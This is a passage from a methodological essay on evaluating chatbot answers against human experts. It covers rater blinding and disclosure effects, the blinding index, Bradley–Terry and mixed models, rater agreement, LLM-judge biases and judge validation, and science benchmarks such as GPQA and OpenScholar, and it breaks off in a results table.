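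The person who analyses the ratings should see only coded labels until the method is settled. Otherwise, they might drop a rater or change an adjustment after seeing which side benefits. Feng and colleagues fixed their analysis in advance, and their statistician worked without knowing which system was which. These precautions mattered more than usual because OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the doctors.

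### What happens when raters know the source

Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025), in *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content*, tested the effect of disclosure on answers from five fields. They took 25 popular questions from Quora and Stack Overflow, five per field, with one human answer to each. They then put the same questions to four chatbots: Llama 3.1 405b, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

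The 846 participants in the final sample came through Prolific and were about 30 years old on average. Each saw up to five questions, with the human answer beside one of the chatbots' answers, and chose between the two. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the source of each answer (401 people) or not (445 people).

Participants who didn't know the source chose the human answer in 588 of 2,006 cases (29.3%), and those who did know chose it in 583 of 1,773 (32.9%). The chatbots' win rate therefore fell from about 71% to 67%. Participants still favoured chatbot answers when they knew the source, although the paper's full title says that users favour chatbot content "until they know it's AI".

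The difference of 3.6 points has a margin of error of about ±3 points if the choices are treated as independent. The true margin should be somewhat wider, since most people made several choices. The paper's regression, which uses 3,206 of the choices and adjusts for things like age and education, gives a smaller effect of 0.109 in log-odds, or a little over two points. Disclosure probably helped the human answers, but the effect was small and could be close to zero.

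The public part of the study's registration, *Evaluating User Bias in Content Preference*, says that the researchers would not reveal the source and doesn't mention a group that would learn it. A comparison with such a group may have been planned in the hidden part of the registration, but readers can't confirm this.

### Did disclosure matter more in some fields?

Parshakov and colleagues also report that the effect of disclosure varied by field. Knowing the source moved choices towards the human answer by roughly four or five points in health and two points in the humanities and life sciences. The paper describes a "significant negative preference" for human answers in the humanities and life sciences when people knew the source, but the negative coefficients for those two fields, −0.111 and −0.130, are differences from health, where the effect was 0.206. Adding them to the health figure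 gives positive effects of 0.095 for the humanities and 0.076 for the life sciences. The physical and social sciences didn't differ significantly from health.

Even the smaller claim, that the effect was weaker in the humanities and life sciences than in health, isn't well supported. The paper clusters its standard errors by gender, though the natural cluster is the participant. Clustering allows for related answers within a group and estimates the uncertainty from how much the groups vary. It usually needs dozens of groups to work, but here there are only two, or three counting people who didn't state their gender.

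A rough calculation shows that some of the published standard errors are far too small. The regression has about 640 choices per field. Even if all of them were independent, the standard error for a difference between two fields would be about 0.24. The paper reports 0.244 for the physical sciences, but only 0.017 for the humanities and 0.061 for the life sciences, which had a similar number of choices. With a standard error of 0.24, neither of the estimated differences, −0.111 and −0.130, is distinguishable from zero. The paper's finding that disclosure affected men but not women has the same problem.

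The questions and answers are another reason for caution. The table shows one question from each field and the average answer length in words, with the four chatbots weighted equally.

| Field | One of the five questions | Human | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences | What does the yield keyword do in Python? | 302 | 306 |
| Life sciences | Why do bugs fly into lights? | 268 | 282 |
| Health | What role does therapy play in treating anxiety? | 306 | 362 |
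| Social sciences | How can we spot the next financial bubble? | 280 | 342 |
| Humanities | Which religion is right? | 169 | 276 |

With five questions per field, a single unusual one can change a field's result. The social sciences include a question about the best sports team ever, and the physical sciences include one about why people joke that Nokia phones are indestructible. People may object to a chatbot telling them which religion is right, but that doesn't show how they would react to one explaining a treaty.

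Differences in answer length can't explain the overall effect of disclosure, because both groups saw the same answers, but they do make the fields harder to compare. Chatbot answers were 63% longer than human ones in the humanities and only 1% longer in the physical sciences, and a label may matter less when one answer is clearly fuller. The study provides reasonable evidence that disclosure has a small effect on lay readers, but almost none about differences between fields.

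### Other experiments with labels

Most other research also finds that labels affect judgement. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reviews 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use reduced trust, even among people who already suspected it. It also describes research in which the penalty appeared when people believed that only some of the texts in front of them were AI-generated, as raters in a side-by-side comparison often do.

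Labels may raise the ratings of human answers as well as lower those of chatbot answers. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people trusted comments labelled as human more than comments with no label. When raters have to choose between two answers, either effect favours the human one.

Knowing the source doesn't always lower a chatbot's ratings. In *The effects of perceived AI use on content perceptions*, Rae (2024) showed people human-written texts and attributed them to a person, a person with AI help, or an AI. Participants thought less of the creator when they believed AI was involved, but their judgements of the content didn't change. Landrum and colleagues (2026) suggest that people who distrust traditional medical authority may look more favourably on health advice from AI. Researchers therefore can't correct for raters knowing the source by adding a few points to the chatbot's score.

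*LLM or Human?* (2026) cites work in which disclosure made some readers very critical and left others unaffected. This variation matters most in studies with few raters. LLM judges need blinding too, since Haverals and Martin (2025) report in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* that both language models and human readers are biased towards texts attributed to people.

### How raters see through the blind

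Removing names does little if the writing itself reveals the source, as happened in *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025). The study used an exam that lawyers must pass before they can file cases in India's Supreme Court. Five advocates who already held the qualification marked answers to three papers from the 2023 exam. Each chatbot script was paired with one by the exam's top scorer, and the advocates weren't told which was which.

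The chatbots had instructions to write like a candidate and not to reveal what they were, but some answers began with phrases like "In my capacity as a legal AI". Others were recognizable by their long, general introductions, where an examiner expects short points. The advocates often commented that they suspected AI. In its ethics statement, the paper says blinding ensured that the advocates couldn't tell the scripts apart, but reports their suspicions in the same paragraph.

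The design may also have revealed the source of each script. According to the main text, the scripts were in random order, but the grading instructions list Script A as the chatbot's and Script B as the human's. Each advocate also received the same human script three times, paired with a different chatbot's script each time, so the repeated script was easy to identify as human. In 14 of the 15 combinations of advocate and paper, the human script got the same mark in all three pairs. The advocates probably recognised it and reused their marks.

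All five advocates gave the human script a higher total than any chatbot's. It averaged 228.4 marks across the three papers, against 202.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the three chatbots. Suspicion of AI could have lowered the chatbots' marks, but it can't have been decisive on every paper, because Gemini averaged 72.0 on the ethics paper and the human 72.4. The advocates also gave substantive reasons for deducting marks, such as missing precedents. The baseline was also demanding, since few lawyers write as well as the top scorer.

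Style can't be completely separated from quality here, because the marking scheme gave marks for professional language suited to the court. An advocate who disliked an "AI-sounding" answer may have been applying the scheme correctly. Rewriting the chatbot's answers to sound human would have improved the blind but removed a real weakness from the comparison.

Citations can also show which AI system wrote an answer, because each system tends to draw on particular journals and cite them in its own way. Feng and colleagues therefore based their main analysis on answers shown without citations. They randomly assigned about two thirds of their 149 doctors to see only the text and the rest to see the text with citations. The results below are OpenEvidence's win difference, its percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses against the other three systems.

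| What doctors judged | Text only | With citations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 | 35.7 |
| Clinical utility | 29.6 | 46.2 |
| Quality of sources | 38.8 | 59.3 |
| Ease of checking | 26.2 | 59.7 |

OpenEvidence did better on every measure when doctors could see its citations. That makes sense for the quality of sources, which is hard to judge without seeing them. The 11-point rise for accuracy is harder to interpret, because the citations didn't change the text. Doctors may have recognised a tool they liked, or good references may have given them sound reasons to believe the answer. The study can't separate these explanations, but OpenEvidence also led when its citations were hidden, so doctors recognising the tool by its citations can't explain its whole advantage.

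Experience with a chatbot can also undermine blinding. Doctors with OpenEvidence accounts gave it a win difference of 33.8 for accuracy, compared with 22.6 among other doctors. Feng and colleagues note that users may have become accustomed to its style. Users may also have signed up because they value the kind of answer it gives. The result among non-users is safer to quote, but only 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors invited completed the survey, so neither group is a typical sample.

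*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) reports that people get better at spotting AI text when they are told after each guess whether they were right. Raters should therefore get no feedback on sources during a study. In *Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering* (2025), people who knew more about AI were not significantly better at identifying which software planning documents it had written. Participants attributed too many documents of both kinds to AI, so raters can also wrongly suspect that a human answer came from AI.

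### Measuring the blind with a guess

The contract law professors didn't report recognising the chatbots, but silence is weak evidence. A better test is to ask raters which answer they think came from the chatbot and let them say that they are unsure. Medical researchers summarise such guesses with a measure that the statistician Heejung Bang and colleagues proposed in 2004:

blinding index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) / all responses

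Suppose that 120 raters each judge one pair, and that 72 guess the source correctly, 30 guess incorrectly and 18 are unsure. The index is (72 − 30)/120, or 0.35. It would be 1 if everyone were right, 0 if correct and incorrect guesses were equally common, and −1 if everyone were wrong. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, list 0.2 and 0.3 as common limits for a successful blind but call them ad hoc. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.20 to 0.50, so the raters guessed better than chance, but the interval is too wide to show whether the blind was slightly imperfect or quite poor.

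By the same measure, HC3's frequent ChatGPT users, who picked out the chatbot's English answer 90% of the time, would score 0.80. Scores can be much lower when the material contains little prose. In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, cardiologists reviewed heart measurements from an AI system or a human specialist. They guessed the source correctly in 32.3% of cases and incorrectly in 24.2%, for an index of about 0.08. A trial of AI for screening newborns' brain scans had an index close to zero.

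The index can mislead when raters see one answer at a time. If they guess "chatbot" for 75% of all answers regardless of source, the index is 0.5 for the chatbot answers and −0.5 for the human ones, although the guesses contain no information. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (Petroff, Bacak and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by comparing the two groups. Here, its index would be the share of chatbot answers that raters label "chatbot" minus the share of human answers that they label "chatbot", which is zero. The problem doesn't arise when raters must pick the chatbot's answer from a pair, because they can't choose both.

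Petroff and colleagues also advise against an "unsure" option, because its use depends heavily on how researchers ask. At two sites of the same heart trial, 29% and 72% of patients said they didn't know which treatment they had received. If the 18 unsure raters in the example above had no idea, removing the option would leave the index at about 0.35, because about nine would guess correctly and nine incorrectly. If they had a hunch that they were reluctant to state, the index would rise.

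### Why a correct guess doesn't prove bias

Raters may guess the source correctly because they infer it from which answer they preferred. Suppose a chatbot wins 75% of comparisons, and raters can't recognise its style but assume the better answer is the chatbot's. They will be right 75% of the time, and the index will be 0.5, even though no knowledge of the source influenced their choices. If they instead assume the better answer is the human's, the index will be −0.5.

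Medical researchers have the same difficulty, because a patient who recovers may correctly guess that they received the real drug. The 2001 version of CONSORT, the main reporting standard for clinical trials, included an item on tests of blinding, but a later version dropped it. In a paper on measuring the success of blinding in placebo-controlled trials, Rebecca Webster and colleagues explain that such tests can mislead people about why a blind failed. *Do randomized clinical trials with inadequate blinding report enhanced placebo effects* argues that dropping the item deprived researchers of useful information.

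Asking raters to guess before they rate would avoid this problem but create a worse one, because they would start looking for signs of AI. Asking after every pair has much the same effect from the second pair onwards. The cleanest solution is to have a separate group of similar people guess the sources without rating the answers. The researcher can then check whether the chatbot still wins as often on pairs where this group couldn't tell which answer was the chatbot's. If the raters themselves have to guess, they should do so after their last rating and give a reason, because "it said it was an AI" is much stronger evidence of a failed blind than "it was more thorough".

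The index can also be used to estimate how much bias could affect the win rate. Suppose that believing an answer came from a chatbot changes its chance of being chosen by *b* percentage points. A correct guess then changes the chatbot's chance by *b*, and an incorrect guess changes it by −*b*. If unsure raters are unaffected, the chatbot's win rate changes by *b* times the index. With an index of 0.35 and a bias of 10 points in favour of AI, the win rate would be 3.5 points too high.

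If the chatbot in this example won 67% of comparisons, bias alone could explain its lead only if *b* were about 49 points. Raters with no other preference would have to choose the answer they thought was the chatbot's in 99% of comparisons. If the chatbot won 52%, a bias of six points would be enough. A bias against AI couldn't explain either lead, because it would lower the chatbot's win rate.

This calculation assumes that raters didn't base their guesses on their verdicts and that suspecting a source affects them as much as knowing it would. A researcher can estimate *b* by showing the true sources to a random group of raters, as Parshakov and colleagues did. Their figure of 3.6 points came from lay readers, and specialists who feel strongly about AI could react much more.

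## Scoring the answers and computing the result

After blinding the answers, the researcher has to choose raters and decide what they will record and how to turn their judgements into a result. These decisions determine whether the study can measure accuracy, expert preference or reader preference.

### Choosing the raters

Specialists in a question's exact subject are the right people to judge accuracy. Other experts in the field can say which answer a professional would respect, but a historian of Rome may not notice a wrong date in an answer about the Peace of Westphalia. Lay readers can say which answer they understand and would rather receive. Comparing the texts themselves mostly requires counting rather than raters.

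In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, researchers asked lay raters only about qualities they could judge without medical training. The five raters assessed whether a medical model's answers addressed the intent of the question and were helpful.

Specialists matter most when an error sounds confident. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, ChatGPT 3.5, a model from 2023, described tazobactam, which doctors give alongside an antibiotic, as a sedative. It also described Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller. Someone unfamiliar with these drugs has no reason to doubt either statement. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* cites an experiment in which patients often trusted medical advice from AI more than from clinicians, even when the AI was wrong.

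Medical training alone doesn't ensure that a rater will find the errors. The doctor with four years' experience found fewer errors in ChatGPT's answers than the doctor with one year, although the specialist with 23 years found the most. With only one doctor at each level of experience, the study can't separate expertise from personal strictness. It is safer to have at least two specialists check each answer and list the errors they find, so they can resolve disagreements by looking up the facts.

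### Paired choices, scales and rubrics

Every way of recording a judgement leaves something out:

| Instrument | What the rater does | What the researcher loses |
|---|---|---|
| Paired choice without ties | Picks the better answer | How much better it is, and whether the rater saw any difference |
| Paired choice with ties | Picks an answer or calls a tie | How much better it is, and weak preferences that raters report as ties |
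| Rating scale | Scores each answer, often from 1 to 5 | A common standard between raters, and small differences between good answers |
| Rubric | Marks each criterion as met or not met | Anything that the list leaves out |

Ties can be very common. For *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), researchers planted factual errors in answers, and experts compared an AI pipeline's versions with versions written by other experts. The experts doing the comparing called 85% of the pairs ties. If they had been forced to choose, most of their votes would have been close to random.

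If the researcher allows ties, the win rate depends on how the researcher counts them. Suppose a chatbot wins 40 of 100 comparisons, loses 20 and ties 40. Its win rate is 40% of all comparisons, 60% if a tie counts as half a win, and 67% if ties are excluded. Reporting the number of wins, losses and ties lets readers calculate whichever rate they prefer.

Rating scales show how far apart two answers are, but raters use the numbers differently. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot answers about mental health on eight five-point scales. Their average scores ranged from 3.64 to 4.19, even though they had trained together for 90 minutes. If the strictest of them had scored most of the human answers in a comparison, those answers would have looked worse than they were. Each rater should therefore score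 both the human and the chatbot answer to a question.

Extra scales don't always add information. The psychiatrists' scores for the severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.914, so the psychiatrists hardly distinguished between the two.

Rubric results depend on how researchers combine the criteria into a score. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots on 615 questions from business school cases, using rubrics based on the instructors' solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 88.4% of the criteria on average, but it met every criterion on only 49.6% of the questions. The average makes its answers look nearly complete, although about half of them missed at least one criterion. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that neither figure counts false statements the rubric doesn't cover.

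### Checking accuracy claim by claim

To measure accuracy separately from preference, the researcher can split each answer into claims that a specialist can check one at a time. The physicist's answer about ice contains about three: ice is less dense than water, its molecules form an open lattice, and it takes up roughly 9% more space. The chatbot's answer contains about eight, and one of them, that water is densest at 0 °C, is false. The chatbot's error rate is therefore about 12.5%, and the physicist's is zero.

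The specialist marks each claim as true, false or impossible to verify, notes how serious any error is, and lists omissions separately. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, the evaluators sometimes counted missing information as an error, which may explain why that study's specialist found "errors" in 17.1% of the physicians' answers.

The researcher should report errors both per claim and per answer, because longer answers have more chances to go wrong. If each claim has a 2% chance of being false, about 6% of three-claim answers and 15% of eight-claim answers will contain an error. In the medication study, the median physician answer had 77 words and the median chatbot answer had 186. At the physicians' error rate per word, about 36% of answers as long as the chatbot's would have contained an error. The specialist found errors in 55.7% of the chatbot's answers, so length doesn't explain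 the whole gap between the chatbot and the physicians.

Ideally, one group of people checks the claims and a separate group of raters chooses between the answers. The checkers can see expert and chatbot claims in random order, without the full answers, so a pleasant style can't influence them. The researcher can then report how often raters preferred an answer with a serious error. The researcher can also plant a few known errors among the claims to see how many the checkers miss.

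### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model, which Salinas and colleagues used to rank the professors and chatbots, gives each competitor a strength, *β*:

P(*i* beats *j*) = exp(*βi*) / (exp(*βi*) + exp(*βj*))

Only the gap between two strengths affects the predicted win rate, so the researcher can set one of them to zero. Suppose a chatbot wins 75% of its comparisons with experts. The gap is the log-odds of winning, ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. Setting the experts' strength to 0 and the chatbot's to 1.10 gives a predicted win rate of exp(1.10) / (exp(1.10) + exp(0)), or 3/(3 + 1), which is the original 75%.

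The model can also predict the results of comparisons that never took place. If a newer chatbot wins 60% of comparisons with the first one, the gap between them is ln(0.60/0.40), or 0.41. The newer chatbot is therefore 1.51 above the experts, and the model predicts it would beat them about 82% of the time. This prediction assumes that raters value the same things in every comparison. If they choose between chatbots on style but between chatbots and experts on accuracy, the prediction may be badly wrong.

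If raters tend to choose the first answer, the researcher can add a term for order. *DIAL* (2026) traces this extension to Davidson and Beaver in 1977. With a gap of 1.10 and an order effect of 0.3, the chatbot would win 80% of comparisons when its answer came first and 69% when it came second.

The model handles one-sided results poorly. In the medication study, the specialist preferred the physician's answer in all 70 pairs. No finite gap produces a win rate of exactly 100%, so the raw count is more informative there.

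### A model for questions, raters and fields

The basic Bradley–Terry model treats every choice as independent. A mixed model allows for the fact that some questions are harder than others and some raters stricter. For scores on a rating scale, it can take this form:

score = *a* + *b* × source + *c*(field) + *d*(field) × source + *u*(question) + *v*(rater) + error

Source is 1 for a chatbot answer and 0 for an expert answer. One field is the reference, with *c* and *d* set to zero, so *b* is the chatbot's lead in that field. For every other field, *c* is the difference from the reference field in the experts' average score, and *d* is the difference in the chatbot's lead. These are fixed effects, which the researcher wants to estimate individually. The question and rater terms, *u* and *v*, are random effects. The model treats them as samples from all the questions and raters the study could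 have used. Like the design effect, this accounts for clustering, but it covers questions and raters at once.

With paired choices, the model predicts the log-odds that the chatbot wins:

log-odds of a chatbot win = *b* + *d*(field) + *u*(question) + *v*(rater)

The *c* term disappears because both answers in a pair come from the same field.

In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026), six diabetes clinicians wrote 144 answers and then rated one another's answers alongside 144 from a system built on GPT-5.1. The analysis used a mixed-effects model like the first one, with source as a fixed effect and patient case and rater as random effects. The chatbot's answers scored 0.782 points higher than the clinicians' on a five-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.692 to 0.872.

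That interval is probably too narrow. The model allows some clinicians to be stricter than others, but it assumes they all favour the chatbot's answers by the same amount. A random slope would let the chatbot's lead vary from rater to rater. With only six raters, that variation could add a lot of uncertainty about what other clinicians would prefer.

To find out whether the chatbot's lead differs between fields, the researcher has to test *d*, the source-by-field interaction. Running a separate significance test in each field doesn't answer the question. Suppose that the results are as follows:

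| | Chatbot's lead | Standard error | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Humanities | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Difference | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.48 |

The chatbot's lead is significant in the physical sciences and not in the humanities, but the difference between the two fields is well within what chance could produce. The results therefore don't show that the chatbot is better only at science. With five fields, the researcher should test all four values of *d* together before comparing any pair.

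Guo, Lai and colleagues fitted their model separately to each of six question topics, such as food and exercise, and found the chatbot ahead in all six. They would need an interaction test to tell whether its lead was larger for some topics than for others.

Even a significant difference between disciplines may not carry over to new questions. In the business benchmark, the chatbots' average scores ranged from 80.1% in marketing and sales to 95.0% in business and government relations, and the differences between disciplines were jointly significant. But when Patel and colleagues predicted scores on held-back cases, predictions based on discipline were no more accurate than the overall average. The case a question came from explained about 22% of the variation in scores, while discipline explained 3.6%. Some of the apparent ranking of disciplines may therefore come from the particular cases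 in each.

### When raters disagree

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is a common measure of agreement on rating scales. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the raters or chance. Jafari and colleagues found a single-rater ICC of 0.269 across all eight scales, and they treat anything below 0.40 as poor.

Averaging the raters' scores helps if their disagreement is random. With *k* raters and a single-rater ICC of *r*, the reliability of the average is *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). For an *r* of 0.269, three raters give a reliability of 0.525, and nine are needed to exceed 0.75.

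But the psychiatrists' disagreement was systematic. On the scale measuring whether an answer was clear about the chatbot's limits, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, while another's scores averaged 3.82. Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist gave high marks only if the chatbot explicitly said that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if it didn't claim to be giving therapy and suggested professional help. Both standards are reasonable, but averaging the two psychiatrists' scores produces a number that reflects neither.

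Low agreement between raters can mean that they were careless or that they had different ideas of quality. Showing each rater some of the same answers twice helps to tell these apart. If raters contradict their own earlier scores, they are guessing or not paying attention. If they repeat their scores but disagree with each other, they have different standards, and the researcher should report each rater's results as well as the average.

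Agreement between raters can also be low because the answers are similar in quality. Guo, Lai and colleagues found an ICC of only 0.087 for clinical accuracy. The average accuracy scores were 4.40 for the chatbot and 3.84 for the clinicians, so there may have been few bad answers to agree about.

Chance-corrected measures of agreement also need care, because they depend on how votes are recorded. In the medication study, the three doctors cast only three of their 210 votes for a chatbot answer, and the paper reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.943 for these choices. That figure is consistent with recording votes as "Answer A" or "Answer B", which random placement makes about equally common. Had the same votes been recorded as "physician" or "chatbot", alpha would have been about zero, because people who nearly always choose the physician would agree about as often by chance. Reporting the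 raw percentage of agreement, about 97% here, prevents this confusion.

### Biases in LLM judges

LLM judges are cheap enough to rate thousands of pairs of answers, but many choose differently when the two answers swap places. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) favoured the first answer on average, while other judges favour the second. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined 908 pairs in which position biased Claude Haiku 4.5's choice. The model chose the second answer in both orders for 794 of them and the first in both orders for only one.

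*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from four families of older open-weight models and found that 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the two answers were swapped. Random indecision can't explain a rate this high, because a judge that ignores order and picks a given answer with probability *p* reverses itself with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%. Newer models have the problem too. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 reversed itself on 55.6% of pairs in one set of long answers.

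The usual remedy for position bias is to run every comparison in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as ties. This doesn't remove a preference for long answers. When human raters in *PRIMEAPE* called a tie and the LLM judge didn't, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) used human verdicts to correct for length and format. The judge's agreement with people rose from 58% to 86% on a set of pairs where length was misleading, and barely changed on ordinary pairs, from 94% to 93%.

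Judges may also favour models from their own family, but this is easy to mismeasure. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, the Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers much more support than it gave other models' answers, while the Yi judge showed no such pattern. Qwen's answers were simply better, however, and Yi's were worse. The fair test is to compare how different judges treat the same answers:

| Answers from | Support from the same family's judge | Average support from the other judges |
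|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

By this measure, both judges favoured their own family by 7.6 percentage points. The lifts for all four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten more recent judges and reported that apparent self-preference disappeared after controlling for confounding factors, so the problem may not affect every current model. It also found that Llama 4 Maverick, the judge that ranked newer chatbots in the contract law study, used two adjacent numbers for at least 81% of its scores on each scale. This clustering matters less for paired choices, but it is a reason to test a judge on the task it will perform.

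Adding more judges won't remove a bias they share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), LLM judges' ratings of how wordy an answer was correlated at 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

### The Polish appeal-board examination

An LLM judge can give nearly the same marks as experts for language but completely different marks for substance. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three chatbots on the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each chatbot drafted a judgment in an invented case. The official committee marked the drafts, and so did GPT-4o, which had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

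| Chatbot | Marked by | Substance (of 90) | Language (of 10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Committee | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| | GPT-4o | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Committee | 23 | 7 | 30 |
| | GPT-4o | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | Committee | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| | GPT-4o | 77 | 8 | 85 |

The pass mark was 50, so all three chatbots failed by the committee's scores and passed easily by GPT-4o's. The widest gap was in the use of legal provisions, where the committee gave every chatbot 0 out of 30 and GPT-4o gave each one 28. Some drafts cited articles that don't exist. The committee members admitted that the drafts had seemed convincing at first and that they found the faults only on closer reading.

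The test was small, with one case, three drafts and one judge model, GPT-4o, which is now old. The committee marked the drafts after the real examination and probably knew that chatbots had written them, which may have made it harsher. Its reported comments also contradict each other, since it faulted Claude for naming one adjudicator instead of three and GPT-4.1 for naming several when the case required one. But harshness can't explain why GPT-4o scored Bielik's draft, which the committee found unintelligible, within five points of the best draft.

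### Validating a judge on human ratings

The business benchmark also used an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Patel and colleagues checked against human graders. Three annotators with experience grading business cases each assessed the same ten chatbot answers. They wrote their own rubrics and scored the answers before seeing the automated results.

The automated judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the human scores and were 6.4 points higher on average. The judge came within ten points of a human score 40% of the time, while two humans came that close to each other 46.7% of the time. The judge therefore did almost as well as another annotator, but the annotators agreed poorly. On one answer, their scores ranged from 0% to 100%. The correlation is also very uncertain. Even if all 30 human scores were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.75.

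When shown the automated scores, the annotators rated 96% of them as acceptable or mainly acceptable. This is weaker evidence than the blind scores, because people often accept judgments they are shown. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who reviewed an LLM judge's assessments of teaching videos caught only 44% of the errors the researchers had planted.

Patel and colleagues also had two other models regrade the answers. All three judges ranked the chatbots in the same order overall, but they gave identical rankings on only 35% of individual questions. An LLM judge may therefore be useful for averages over hundreds of questions but unreliable on any one of them.

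The validation sample should include human answers and answers from each chatbot, in every field. A judge's scores can correlate highly with experts' scores and still be biased. In *Quantify unmet medical need across the disease landscape*, a language model's ratings of diseases by mortality had a correlation of 0.845 with experts' ratings but differed from them systematically. Such a bias can change which side wins if it isn't the same for both sides, for example if the judge adds six points only to chatbot answers.

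The researcher can use the human ratings to correct such a bias. Suppose an LLM judge picks the chatbot in 80% of 800 pairs. On another 200 random pairs, the judge picks the chatbot 79% of the time and specialists pick it 67% of the time. The judge's rate is 12 points too high relative to the specialists', so the corrected win rate is 80 − 12 = 68%.

If the judge and the specialists agreed on 80% of the 200 pairs, the margin of error is about ±6.6 points. The specialists' 200 choices alone would give ±6.5, so with this simple correction the judge's 800 extra verdicts don't narrow the margin. If they agreed on 88% of the pairs, the most that a 12-point gap allows, the margin would fall to about ±5.3.

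## Results in the physical and life sciences

A chatbot can answer a science question correctly but give a false explanation or cite a paper that does not support the answer. Suppose a student asks at what temperature water boils at 3,000 metres. A chatbot replies that it boils at about 90 °C because thin air carries heat away from the pan faster, and it cites a paper on high-altitude baking. The temperature is correct, but the actual cause is lower air pressure. The paper may exist and still contain nothing about boiling points.

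An answer's final result, the claims in its explanation and the support from its cited papers need separate checks. Chatbots have clearly overtaken specialists on final results, at least in multiple-choice tests. The evidence on explanations and citations is older and more mixed.

### Final results: GPQA

GPQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology that specialists wrote to be hard to answer even with a web search. According to *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 scored 39% and experts scored 70% when GPQA came out in November 2023. Margondai and colleagues give the experts' score as 65%, or 74% after discounting errors that the experts themselves identified. Newer models have scored above all three expert figures. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% in December 2024, and GPT-5.2 scored 92% a year later.

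By September 2026, the best models scored close to full marks on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 96.0% for that model and 92.6% to 95.3% for five others. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index that month because scores had become too high to separate the best models. Some of the last few points may be out of reach, since an audit found that most, but not all, of the questions were valid. Newer science tests still separate the models. On Terminal-Bench Science, five of the same six scored between 21.4% and 64.6%.

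GPQA's questions have been public for three years, so recent models may have been trained on some of them. But models have also met high human standards on new problems. Margondai and colleagues cite the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where Google's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard within the time limit for human contestants.

GPQA results are good evidence that chatbots now pick the correct answer more often than a typical specialist does. GPQA is scored only on the option chosen, so a chatbot that picks the right option for a false reason still gets full marks.

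Wang and colleagues at OpenAI built FrontierScience partly to examine reasoning as well as final answers. Its public version has 100 short-answer problems in the style of the science olympiads and 60 research problems, each of which should take a scientist at least three to five hours. A ten-point rubric for each research problem covers intermediate steps as well as the conclusion, and an answer needs seven points to pass. GPT-5.2 solved 77% of the olympiad problems and 25% of the research problems, with GPT-5 as the judge.

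The research problems are also harder, so that gap doesn't measure how much worse the model is at explaining than at getting results. The team discarded or rewrote problems on which OpenAI's own models did well, which lowers both scores. The problem writers' solutions define full marks, so those solutions can't serve as a human baseline, and the 25% score doesn't show that GPT-5.2 is worse than a scientist.

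### OpenScholar against scientists

The OpenScholar study compared chatbot answers with prose that scientists wrote without AI. OpenScholar draws on a database of 45 million open-access papers, which Asai and colleagues split into 250-word passages. For each question, a search program picks the 100 closest passages and adds results from the web and from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for papers. A second program ranks everything by relevance and passes the best ten passages to a language model. The model drafts an answer, writes up to three comments on the draft, searches again if it noted a gap, and revises. It then checks that every claim needing a citation has one.

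Twelve PhD students and postdoctoral researchers wrote 108 questions about recent research in computer science, physics and biomedicine, and answered them with citations. They all had at least three years of research experience and had written several papers. They could search the web but not use chatbots, and they spent 56 minutes per question on average.

Sixteen scientists, including the 12 writers, then compared each expert answer with answers from GPT-4o without search and from OpenScholar's small-model and GPT-4o versions. Nobody judged answers to their own questions. The last three columns show how far each system's average score was above or below the experts' on a five-point scale.

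| System | Wins | Ties | Losses | Coverage | Organisation | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% | −0.2 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
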